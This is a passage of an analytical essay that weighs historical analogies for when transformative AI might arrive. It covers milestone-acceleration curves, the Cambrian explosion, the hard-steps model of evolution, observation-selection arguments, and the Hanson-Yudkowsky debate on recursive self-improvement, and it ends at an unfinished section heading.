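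A logarithmic axis of time before the present encourages this habit because it gives the period from one to ten years ago as much room as the period from one billion to ten billion years ago, and a compiler may feel that both need an event. The axis doesn't itself create shrinking gaps, since evenly spaced events would still show equal gaps on the other axis. Modis went further and sorted his 302 dates into intervals that grow logarithmically with distance from the present, choosing them so that each contained one cluster. He then took one milestone from each interval, which largely guarantees that the gaps will shrink. However, he says that the thirteen lists also show the pattern when he plots them separately.

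Korotayev's main reply to charges of bias is that Modis and Panov worked independently and got nearly the same curve. That is good evidence against one person picking events to suit a theory, but much weaker evidence against a habit both compilers share. A later attempt to widen the sources has the same limitation. For *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, a few of whom suggested one or two events each, and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT. A language model trained on existing histories is likely to give events the same relative importance as those histories do.

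### Do eyes and printing belong in one series?

A ratio that held for natural selection, which produced eyes, has no obvious reason to hold for human invention, which produced printing. Modis's own data also suggest that the acceleration isn't continuous. When he looked more closely at the 2002 milestones, he found that major events came at a roughly constant rate for nearly 800 million years, a period that includes the Cambrian explosion. The pace then rose sharply with the evolution of humans. A line through the whole series hides that long steady period.

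The best reply is that one mechanism may underlie all the transitions. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose that new things come from combining existing ones, whether genes, tools or ideas. Each addition multiplies the number of possible combinations, so new things appear faster and faster. Their model reproduces both Modis's and Panov's lists. But they know of no specific mechanism behind these milestones, so they assume that any combination could matter. This is plausible for inventions, since a printing press combines movable type, ink and a screw press, but it is harder to see how the first dinosaurs became part of a later milestone.

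Work by Bellina and colleagues also weakens the case for a date. The model has an end date only if time and the number of milestones vary smoothly. If the process moves one step at a time, growth is still explosive, but the total is finite at every date, so there is no singularity. The researchers warn against using the fitted values for long-term prediction.

### A test with old lists

Lists from earlier centuries could help show whether the convergence is real or an effect of perspective. A researcher could collect world chronologies published in about 1700, 1800 and 1900, take the events that each author treated as most important, and calculate an end date for each list by a rule fixed in advance. The lists should start with the invention of writing, because scholars in 1700 didn't know the age of the Earth. If history is converging on a date near 2030, all three lists should give end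 dates roughly there, with wide errors. If the apparent convergence is an effect of perspective, each list should give an end date not long after its own publication. Cutting a modern list off at 1700 wouldn't work as well, because a modern author chose the early events with hindsight.

Past calculations offer a crude version of this test. In 2003 Panov got a date of 2004, in 2006 Schmidhuber got 2040, and in 2018 Korotayev got 2027 and 2029. These dates are all fairly close to the time of writing, but that would also be true if the series really ended around 2030. Adams's calculation is more useful because he wrote a century earlier and got 1921. This favours perspective, but only slightly, because he had assumed most of his numbers. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that technological progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity",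 as Fisher and Severini recount. Modis thinks the word "appearance" hints at an illusion.

The acceleration is real. Coal output and world population rose faster and faster over long periods, which we can see without choosing any milestones. However we divide up the past, people in the nineteenth century saw far more technical change in a lifetime than people did 100,000 years ago. This is a good reason not to expect the next great transition to take as long as the earlier ones did, or to put transformative AI thousands of years away because farming and industry were thousands of years apart. But it barely helps us choose between 2030 and 2130, because every milestone before the last few fits both dates about equally well.

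## What do the Cambrian explosion and the long wait before it show?

The Cambrian explosion is one entry on the milestone charts, and people also use it by itself as a precedent for AI. For about three billion years nearly all life was microscopic. Then most of the major animal groups appeared in the fossil record within a few tens of millions of years. If AI follows the same pattern, a burst of rapid change could follow decades of modest results. Whether the comparison holds depends on how sudden the event was, what set it off and why it took so long to begin.

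### How sudden was it?

The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago. The University of Adelaide's *Biologists measure evolution's Big Bang* (2013) puts the Cambrian explosion between 540 and 520 million years ago. The major animal groups, called phyla, each have their own basic body plan. They include the arthropods (such as insects, spiders and crabs), the molluscs (such as snails and squid) and the chordates (including humans). Most phyla are bilaterians, animals with matching left and right sides.

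These animals had forerunners in the Ediacaran, the period just before the Cambrian. *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* (Budd and Mann, 2020) lists when five successively narrower groups first left fossils. *Trilobite evolutionary rates constrain the duration of the Cambrian explosion* (Paterson, Edgecombe and Lee, 2019) dates the first trilobites, a group of armoured arthropods, somewhat later.

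| Million years ago | First fossil evidence |
|---|---|
| 571 | Animals in the broadest sense, many shaped like fronds |
| 566 | Trails left by animals with muscles |
| 555 | Trails left by bilaterians |
| 545 | Burrows, perhaps dug by the first bilaterians of modern type |
| 535 | Members of particular living branches, such as relatives of arrow worms |
| 521 | Trilobites |

Budd and Mann simulated a random delay between the origin of each of their five groups and its first fossil. When the average delay was much more than ten million years, the groups rarely appeared in the right order. They conclude that the fossils record a real diversification and that each group is unlikely to be more than about ten million years older than its first fossil.

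Genetic evidence gives earlier dates than fossils do. A molecular clock estimates when the last common ancestor of living species lived, using the genetic differences between them and a rate of change calibrated on fossils. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, argue that fossils always give too late a date, because two lineages separate genetically before they look different. Their estimates for the last common ancestor of all living animals average 593 to 613 million years ago, according to *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans*. Budd and Mann had argued that some clocks overestimate the age of unusually successful groups. In their simulations, a group that began 545 million years ago and grew twice as large as expected would appear to have begun about 625 million years ago.

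In 2020 Budd and Mann wrote that nobody had found an indisputable body fossil of a modern-type bilaterian from before the Cambrian. New fossils from southwest China have since filled part of the gap. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The dawn of the Phanerozoic*, describe a site where typical Ediacaran organisms lie alongside many worm-like animals and the oldest known deuterostomes, the branch that includes starfish and vertebrates. The University of Oxford's *‘Big Bang’ of animal life earlier than thought* dates the site to between 554 and 539 million years ago. One of the discoverers, Ross Anderson, suggests in Ware's *Fossil site in China reveals bevy of complex creatures* that other sites of this age may lack such animals only because their rocks didn't preserve them. The new site moves the appearance of complex animals back by up to fifteen million years, making it more gradual but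 still well after the earliest clock dates.

Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe (2013), in *Rates of phenotypic and genomic evolution during the Cambrian explosion*, measured how fast arthropods evolved by estimating how much their anatomy and genes changed along each branch of the family tree and how long each branch lasted. Anatomy changed about 4 times as fast during the explosion as afterwards, and genes about 5.5 times as fast. The rates stayed high whether the researchers assumed that arthropods began 542 or 650 million years ago. Ordinary natural selection can produce evolution this fast, but it was unusual for so many lineages to change quickly at once.

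Arthropods are a poor guide to animals in general, however. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,232 anatomical traits and 203 genes across 16 phyla. Genetic change was fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran, and anatomical change was fastest from the late Ediacaran to the very start of the Cambrian. Peak rates were generally about ten times the background rate, even when the researchers assumed that early animal evolution took the shortest plausible time. They found no specifically Cambrian explosion in the rate of evolution. The number of species and ways of living increased later, building on earlier changes.

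Part of the burst may also be an illusion. Suppose species split and die out at constant average rates. Most small groups soon disappear by chance, so those that survive for 500 million years tend to be ones that happened to multiply quickly at first. Looking back at the survivors, we see a burst followed by a slowdown, although the underlying rates never changed. In *History is written by the victors* (2018), Budd and Mann call this bias the "push of the past". They suspect that a related bias affects the arthropod results, because arthropods are far more numerous than any other group of comparable age. Guo and colleagues also don't trust the later slowdown in their own data, because they sampled few lineages that split after the early period. Histories of technology have the same problem if they cover only the inventions that succeeded.

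### What set it off?

Palaeontologists have proposed many causes for the Cambrian explosion, and several could have worked together. The best known is oxygen, which large, active animals need a lot of. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) treats rising oxygen as a catalyst that made the energetic lives of many-celled organisms possible. Oxygen was plausibly a requirement, but it is less convincing as a trigger. *Uranium Isotope Evidence for Persistent Global Ocean Anoxia Across the Ediacaran–Cambrian Transition* reports chemical traces in Siberian rocks which suggest that the seas stayed short of oxygen across the boundary between the two periods. Oxygen could still have risen in some shallow waters, or have passed the necessary level earlier, but the Siberian evidence makes it harder to argue that the whole ocean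 crossed a threshold just as the animals appeared.

Another proposal is that a new set of genetic controls over how an embryo builds its body could have made many new body plans possible, since a change to one of these control genes can alter the layout of the whole animal. Guo and colleagues found some support for this. Traits connected with development and reproduction began evolving faster before other traits did, and they were the only category to change unusually fast on the branch leading to all animals. However, the researchers sorted anatomical traits and did not trace the control genes themselves. These changes also came tens of millions of years before animals crowded the Cambrian seas, which suggests a long preparation.

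Predation could have started an arms race in which prey evolved shells, burrowing and speed, and predators evolved better ways of catching them. The timing roughly fits, since *Cambrian carbonaceous protoconodonts and the early fossil record of the Chaetognatha* reports grasping spines, much like those that arrow worms use today, from the very earliest Cambrian or even the late Ediacaran. But predators need prey and complex bodies, so predation may be a result of the diversification as well as a cause.

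The biologist Andrew Parker proposed that the evolution of vision set off the explosion by making it much easier to hunt and find mates. This explanation has the weakest support of the four. Trilobites have some of the oldest known fossil eyes, but Paterson and colleagues found that they were already evolving at close to their later background rate by the time they appear. Guo and colleagues found that nervous-system traits, which include the sense organs, were changing fastest in the late Ediacaran. They consider an "information revolution" in the Cambrian the explanation least compatible with the fossils, though this result is based on few branches, whose rates are uncertain. Earlier animals may have had eyes that did not fossilise, so the timing can't rule vision out.

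An animal must have a new trait before the trait can change how it lives, so any of these causes would produce a delay between the anatomical change and its effect on the ecosystem. Guo and colleagues therefore think their rates do little to distinguish between the competing explanations.

### From animals to robots

Gill Pratt relied on the vision theory when he applied the comparison to machines. He had just finished running the Robotics Challenge at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics* (2015), he argued that computing, data storage and communications had been improving exponentially and that two newer technologies could now exploit them. Deep learning would let robots generalise from huge numbers of examples, and "cloud robotics" would let every robot learn from the experience of all the others. The abilities these technologies had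 just given robots included vision, which may have helped start the original explosion.

In Pratt's argument, robots can change quickly because they share experience. *A robot Cambrian explosion* quotes his estimate that people communicate with one another at only about ten bits per second. Machines can instead copy what they have learned in bulk. As the number of robots grows, each one has more experience to draw on, so they become more useful and people build more of them.

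Pratt did not use any of this to give a date. He wrote "It is hard to tell" in a passage that Afflictor reprints, and Hsu's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* quotes him as saying that the timing of tipping points is hard to predict. He also gave the case for a longer wait. Chess programs had beaten the best human players without being able to play noughts and crosses, and robots might likewise improve at one narrow job after another while most real-world problems remained unsolved. He answered that deep learning uses general methods with little built-in knowledge of the task, and that its rapid improvement had surprised even experts.

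Because Pratt named no year, nobody can score his comparison as a forecast. It is also easy to apply too broadly. A later MIT Sloan article presents machines that cook hamburgers to order as early examples of Pratt's explosion. A wide range of robots would resemble the variety of Cambrian animals, but would not by itself be transformative AI.

The Cambrian explosion supports a better argument than the one about eyes. A biologist visiting Earth 600 million years ago, after about three billion years of mostly microscopic life, would naturally have predicted more of the same for a very long time. Yet most animal phyla appeared within the next 100 million years. When a process lacks an ingredient it needs, its results may not show how close that ingredient is. So the modest achievements of AI over several decades would not have been good evidence that transformative AI was far off.

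AI has already had a small episode of this kind. Pratt points out that the algorithms behind deep learning had existed for some time and improved quickly once large amounts of data and computing power became available. Someone who judged neural networks by their results in 2005 would have badly underestimated them. This episode is better evidence about AI than the fossil record is, because it concerns the same technology and we know fairly well what had been missing.

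But the imaginary biologist could also have been wrong in the other direction. Using the same reasoning a billion years earlier, the biologist would have concluded that complex animals might appear at any time, when they were still a billion years away. To predict the date, the biologist would have needed to know which ingredient was missing, how much of it was necessary and how fast it was accumulating. Palaeontologists still disagree about which ingredient was missing, even though they have the geological record and know when complex animals appeared.

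### Millions of years of preparation

The same fossils support a much less dramatic reading, in which the changes look sudden only compared with the billions of years before them. The five groups in Budd and Mann's list took about 36 million years to appear, or about 36 million generations for an animal that breeds once a year.

The Cambrian explosion also had a long preparation. Robin and colleagues point out that eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, existed perhaps 1.6 billion years ago. All animals, plants and fungi are eukaryotes, but for about a billion years eukaryotes were a minor part of ecosystems dominated by bacteria. The explosion also required bodies of many cells, sexual reproduction with eggs and sperm, and eventually hard outer skeletons. Robin and colleagues use the term "facilitating transition" for a step, like the first eukaryotic cell, that is necessary but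 not sufficient for a later upheaval. The genetic basis of vision is old too. Eyes have evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had.

If oxygen was one of the requirements, a physical resource limited evolution, and no improvement in anatomy could have made up for its absence. AI's nearest equivalents are computing power and the electricity to run it. On this reading, the pace of AI progress depends on how fast people can build power stations and chip factories, and a clever idea may not be usable until the hardware exists.

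Transformative AI could still be close on this slower reading, because the preparation may already be mostly complete, just as the genes and cells were in place before the burst. People can also expand computing power deliberately, whereas no animal was trying to raise oxygen levels.

The Cambrian also does not give a usable figure for how fast AI will change things after a threshold. One could take the ratio of the burst's length to the wait before it and apply it to the 70 years that AI has been a research field. A burst of 20 million years after a wait of three billion would correspond to less than six months. A burst of 50 million years, from the first animal fossils to the trilobites, after the billion years that eukaryotes spent as a minor group would correspond to three and a half years. Both sets of dates are defensible, and there is no reason why the ratio should be the same for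 AI.

### Why long waits don't reveal how hard a step was

The wait before the Cambrian is one of several long gaps in the history of life. The physicist Brandon Carter showed in 1983 why the length of such a gap can be a poor measure of how hard the next step was, and the economist Robin Hanson later extended the argument. Both start from the fact that we could not be looking back at these steps unless all of them had happened in time.

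*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes at length an illustration by Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear about the attempt only if all five open in time. In one such success, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks are recognisable from their short times, but the three hard ones all took roughly a quarter of an hour. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take between 0.2 and 0.3 hours in a typical success.

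A short derivation shows where this comes from. Suppose that n steps have to happen in order within a habitable period of T years. Once the earlier steps are complete, step i has a small constant chance λᵢ of happening each year, so it takes 1/λᵢ years on average. Call it a hard step if this average is much longer than T. The probability density for the steps happening at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂(t₂−t₁)) × … × λₙe^(−λₙ(tₙ−tₙ₋₁)).

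Because every step is hard, each exponent is close to zero and each exponential is close to 1. The density is therefore nearly λ₁λ₂…λₙ, whatever the dates are. Every possible set of dates within the period is about equally likely, just as if someone had dropped n points at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces. By symmetry, all the pieces have the same average length:

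expected gap = T / (n + 1).

The last piece is the habitable time left after the final step. The difficulty of the steps affects only the chance that they all happen, which is about λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!. If one step becomes a thousand times harder, about a thousandth as many planets complete the series, but the expected dates of the steps on those planets stay the same.

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion years, so T is about 5.5 billion years. With five hard steps, the expected gap is 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92 billion years. The fifth step would come after about 4.6 billion years on average, close to when humans appeared. This is not strong confirmation, because other numbers of steps fit nearly as well. Individual gaps also vary widely, with a standard deviation of almost 0.8 billion years.

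The time left over does limit how many hard steps there could have been. If 1.1 billion of the 5.5 billion years remain, all n steps were complete after 80 percent of the period, and the chance of finishing at least that early is 0.8ⁿ:

| Hard steps | Expected gap (million years) | Chance of finishing with at least 1.1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,750 | 80% |
| 3 | 1,375 | 51% |
| 5 | 917 | 33% |
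| 7 | 688 | 21% |
| 20 | 262 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 54 | 1 in 5 billion |

These are chances among planets where intelligent life evolved. The entry for seven steps matches the 21 percent that Hanson calculated. Earth's history is consistent with a handful of very lucky events, but not with hundreds.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied the idea to steps such as the origin of life, the first eukaryotic cells and intelligence itself. For each step, they began with a very wide range of possible waiting times and updated on when it happened on Earth. They concluded that the expected waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This conclusion depends heavily on the starting range. Dates can show that a step was not quick, but they can't distinguish a wait of a hundred billion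 years from one of a hundred trillion, so extreme waits keep most of the probability they were given at the start. The researchers accept that a much narrower range, or another explanation for the long gaps, could reverse their conclusion.

Daniel Mills and colleagues proposed another explanation in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* (2025). They argue that there may have been no hard steps. Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex life, and each transition may have followed in reasonable time once the environment allowed it, for example when there was enough oxygen. Hard-steps models treat an innovation that evolved only once as a sign of great luck. Mills and colleagues answer that it may have evolved several times in lineages that later died out, or that the first species to succeed may have left no room for others.

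So what triggered the Cambrian explosion also matters for the hard steps. If a lack of oxygen held animals back, the long quiet period is evidence about ocean chemistry and provides little evidence about how difficult animals were to evolve. The signs of persistently low oxygen count somewhat against a simple version of this view, but they don't show that the delay was due to chance. The difference matters to a forecaster, who could measure a resource as it builds up but couldn't see a chance event coming.

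Under either account, T/(n + 1) doesn't apply to AI. The formula applies to evolution because observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded before a deadline. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, and we would be here to make forecasts whether it was two years away or two hundred. We can therefore treat the years of AI research without it as ordinary evidence, without correcting for our own survival.

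### Could Earth just have been lucky?

Some writers have used the evolution of human intelligence to argue that AI is achievable soon. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued similarly that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too, and before long.

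Shulman and Bostrom object that the argument assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, every intelligent species that looks back will find that evolution produced it. So we can't infer from our own evolution which is true, at least if we reason as though we were picked at random from all intelligent species.

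Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment in which a fair coin determines how many people exist. Heads creates ten people in numbered rooms, and tails creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random sample from whoever exists. Heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, because under heads everyone is in those rooms and under tails only 1 percent of people are. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for outcomes with more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

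The choice between these assumptions greatly affects what we can conclude about evolution. If our existence is evidence for a world with many observers, then intelligence must be fairly easy to evolve, because the easy case produces about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us. Hardly any fossil evidence could outweigh that factor. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the biological evidence does affect the conclusion.

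The most useful evidence comes from abilities that our existence did not require. For example, if echolocation evolves either on 1 percent of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it on Earth favours the second possibility by 100 to 1, because we would be here without it. The intelligence of other animals is similar evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use on a separate branch. Crows and elephants, which separated from our lineage much later, also became intelligent independently. Getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain therefore probably didn't require a very unlikely event.

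In slides on the same problem, Shulman lists three possibilities that this leaves open. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve from that worm. Or there may be a hard step between a crow or a chimpanzee and a human. Or evolving the worm itself may have taken luck, because it had an unusually extensible kind of nervous system that all its descendants inherited. The third possibility is difficult to exclude because, as far as Shulman and Bostrom can tell, nervous systems like these evolved only once. We also can't learn much from the absence of a second species as intelligent as humans, because the first one to develop technology would probably take over the niche, as humans did.

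Timing suggests that at most one hard step has happened since our lineage separated from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that the last two came within 6 million years of each other is only about 0.5 percent. A single step could still cause trouble for engineers if it was the one that mattered for intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument is weakened but still holds. Evolution gives some reason to think that building human-level AI is not extraordinarily difficult, but concluding that it will happen before long requires a separate judgement about engineers. AI systems that already do much of what people do are now more direct evidence on that point. Observation selection also affects Cotra's evolution anchor, her estimate of how much computation evolution used. If intelligence usually evolves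 on planets like Earth, one planet's history is a fair measure of the search. But if it evolves on only one such planet in a million, repeating the search would take about a million times as much computation on average, even though that planet's fossil record might look the same.

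## Does each new kind of replicator or optimiser bring faster change?

Evolution took billions of years to produce people, but people went from the first aeroplane to computers that prove famous theorems in little more than a century. Yudkowsky thinks this is part of a pattern in which change gets faster whenever a better way of searching for good designs appears, and that an AI that redesigns itself would be the next case. He argued this on a blog in late 2008 against Robin Hanson, the economist who extended Carter's argument about hard steps. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable.

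### From accidents to search

Yudkowsky's central idea is the optimisation process, which is anything that regularly finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Shuffling the parts of a car at random will almost certainly not produce anything that drives. Human engineering produces working cars and natural selection produces animals, so both count as optimisation processes.

On this account, there was no search before life began. A star that burned for longer than others didn't pass this on to later stars, so each star formed from scratch. The first replicator could pass on its pattern. Yudkowsky supposes, for illustration, that a self-copying molecule had a one in 10^30 chance of forming and then made ten billion copies, which made the pattern ten billion times more common. Copying errors mattered more, because perfect copying would only have filled a pool with the same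 molecule. A few of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became common and produced errors of their own. This allowed a search to build on its earlier successes for the first time.

Natural selection is slow because it can test a design only by whether organisms built that way reproduce. A complex new organ takes millions of years to evolve. A brain can generalise from a few cases to untried ones and skip most of the bad designs. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

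Brains alone didn't speed up change, though. A cat learns throughout its life, but its knowledge disappears when it dies. A beaver can build a dam but can't work out how to build a beehive. In Yudkowsky's account, change sped up only when human brains could design many kinds of things and pass on what they had learned, first through language and later through writing. By then animals had had brains for more than 500 million years, so even if each new optimiser eventually brings faster change, the delay can be very long.

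### When the searcher improves itself

Most innovations don't change the process that produces new ones. A better-adapted cat doesn't change how natural selection works. Sexual reproduction did change it, by letting selection combine useful mutations from different parents. Writing and science changed how people search for ideas, but a modern scientist's brain is much like that of the first farmers. An AI that understood its own design could make itself better at designing AI, and the improved AI could then find further improvements.

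Yudkowsky's simplest example starts from Moore's law. Suppose human researchers double computing power every 18 months, and then programs running on the newest chips take over the research. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would take 18 / (1 − 0.5) = 36 months.

The same idea also works with continuous growth. Let computing power be e^τ, where τ is the amount of time the researchers have experienced. If they think at a speed proportional to computing power, then

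dτ/dt = e^τ, which gives τ = −ln(C − t),

where t is calendar time and C is a constant. Experienced time becomes infinite when t reaches C. Yudkowsky didn't expect infinite progress, because physics sets limits, and he used the model only to argue that progress would speed up. It also assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. Building a chip factory or running a long experiment doesn't go a thousand times faster because the researchers think a thousand times faster.

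Whether such a loop takes off depends on how much further improvement each improvement allows. If a gain of 1 leads to further gains of k, k² and so on, the total gain is 1 / (1 − k) when k is below 1, and has no limit when k is 1 or more. Yudkowsky imagines running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on itself. If it first gains 20 percent, the extra speed might let it find another 4 percent, then 0.8 percent, and the total gain would level off at 25 percent.

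Fermi's nuclear reactor shows how much a small change in k can matter. In December 1942 each fission caused an average of 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. If k had been 0.9994, chains would have died out after an average of about 1,700 fissions.

A program that can change itself won't necessarily get past this threshold. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion at a space-battle game called Traveller, but then ran out of useful changes to make. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked the kind of insight that lets people solve a whole class of problems at once.

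### Hanson's case for small steps

Hanson objected mainly to the method, because he thought a new idea should be shown to work on things we can check before anyone applies it to the distant future. There are many ways to describe a hammer, and the useful one depends on the question. Its weight and length help predict how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter if you want to hang it on a wall. We learn which descriptions are useful by trying them on many cases. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about innovation and growth, so Hanson preferred those to a new theory of optimisation.

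Hanson then tried to check Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the search process matter most, the greatest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria at 3.5, complex cells at 1.8, sex at 1.1 and animals at 0.6. He thought perhaps two of the five fitted the theory. The dates don't show steady acceleration either, since the gaps are 0.3, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years. And if these were hard steps in Carter's sense, we could learn little from the gaps about how well evolution was searching.

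Hanson thought human history didn't fit well either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before the Industrial Revolution. Hanson guessed that industry took off because economies had become large and dense enough to support networks of specialists.

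Hanson counted no more than three bursts of tools improving one another that had substantially changed the world's growth rate. Many other promising attempts came to little. For example, in 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more big ideas would have saved the project, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

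These improvements also spread. Chimpanzees couldn't acquire the genetic changes that helped early humans, but people could copy their neighbours' farming methods. Hanson therefore expected AI to speed up a whole economy rather than give one machine an overwhelming lead. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, which Hanson thought nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 percent.

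### Can a category be real if it has only two or three members?

Yudkowsky replied that changes to the search process are rare, so most events in the record will be of other kinds, and some of those will be huge. This doesn't make the rare ones unimportant. He argued that they are rare because evolution can't plan ahead. A change that would speed up adaptation over a thousand generations will spread only if it also helps its carriers within the next few. Engineers can look for such changes deliberately.

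The first replicator had no predecessors of its kind, so nobody could have predicted it by extending past trends. Yudkowsky also imagined a sceptic, before human civilisation, who pointed out that brains had existed for hundreds of millions of years without making anything as impressive as a dividing cell. That sounds like a sensible reason to expect little from brains, but the expectation would have been wrong.

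These examples show that a category with one or two members can be real, but not that self-improving AI belongs to it. Yudkowsky chose two novelties that did transform the world, and the same sceptic would have been right about nearly all the others.

Yudkowsky also objected to how Hanson measured progress. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20 percent better at hunting but needs 10 percent more energy. If the supply of prey is fixed, the new wolves can replace the old ones while the total population falls, even though selection has produced better hunters. He preferred to measure how quickly a useful adaptation replaces an old one when conditions change. This is a better measure of search speed, but neither of them had such figures for the great transitions, so using it made the theory harder to test.

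Hanson's evidence was also thin. His series contained only four accelerations (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), and he saw a 25–50% chance that it would not continue roughly as before. He did, however, have the advantage of being able to give growth rates for them.

To make his case, Yudkowsky would need to show that k is above 1 for AI research as a whole, including experiments and chip production, and that it stays there after the easy improvements have been made. Hanson would need to show that the usual limits on innovation still apply when the researchers themselves can be redesigned. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's economic model treated AI workers as cheap people and left out the effects of faster thinking. Hanson answered that the model's single measure of labour already combined the number of workers with their speed and training.

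Since 2008, AI has developed differently from how either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected. Hanson expected emulations of human brains to arrive before hand-coded AI, and he admired Cyc, Lenat's later project to give a computer a large store of common-sense knowledge. Neither approach led to today's leading systems. Yudkowsky was right to doubt that AI would consist of many narrow systems. But he expected the decisive gains to come from insight, while progress has come largely from more computation, at several companies over several years.

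METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is much closer to the evidence the debate lacked, and it suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. However, a loop with k below 1 could also produce a doubling and then level off.

### What biologists mean by a major transition

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, for a purpose unrelated to AI forecasting. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, explains that all eight involve a change in how genetic information passes from one generation to the next. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also devoted much of their work to how separate units came to cooperate.

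The joining of genes into chromosomes is a form of cooperation that needs explaining. Two linked genes take longer to copy than either would alone, so separate genes should spread faster. But if an early cell needs both genes and contains only a few molecules, one of the new cells may lack an essential gene when it divides. Linking the genes makes it more likely that both new cells get both genes. Cooperation can also break down, as when cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body.

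Several of these transitions also appear in Yudkowsky's posts, where he asks how each one affected the search:

| Transition | What changed, for biologists | What it did to the search, for Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules in compartments | Molecules came to depend on one another's success | Opened up many new designs, and arguably changed the search itself |
| DNA | A more reliable store of information | Let genomes hold more, and opened up many new designs |
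| Complex cells | Simpler cells merged | Little |
| Sex | Offspring combined genes from two parents | Changed the search itself; his clearest example |
| Many-celled bodies | Cells specialised and worked together | Opened up many new designs without changing the search |

The biologists' account supports part of the argument about speed. The earliest self-copying molecules could vary in only a few ways, because almost any change stopped them copying, so selection had little variation to act on. Robin and colleagues add that RNA, the probable forerunner of DNA, mutates so readily that it likely limits genomes to about the size of a virus's. With DNA, selection could build and preserve much longer sets of instructions.

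But the theory doesn't cover whether change sped up after each transition. Szathmáry said in 2015 that it concerns the complexity of organisms, not ecosystems, so complex cells can be on the list even though they were obscure for a long time before the Cambrian. He also dropped sex from the list because it didn't fit his model. Robin and colleagues think a new kind of information may bring only small benefits at first, since the first animals that could learn can hardly have known much more than their ancestors. Turney asks only what makes such transitions possible, which doesn't help estimate how likely they are or how soon they might happen.

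### Ideas as replicators

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that ideas, which he called memes, are replicators too. A tune or a recipe spreads as people copy it, and some versions spread better than others. The psychologist Susan Blackmore later proposed that digital information is a third replicator when machines copy, vary and select it without people. One could argue that memes evolve faster than genes and that the third replicator will evolve faster still.

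The usual objection is that people don't copy ideas faithfully. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that they mostly reconstruct them, much as someone retelling a joke remembers the point and makes up the words. If each retelling changes an idea too much, selection can't build up small improvements as it does with genes. Computers can copy a file exactly, so this objection has little force against the third replicator. But selection favours whatever gets copied most, which may be a chain letter rather than a useful design, so faster copying doesn't necessarily produce more capable machines.

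### What the argument implies for the date

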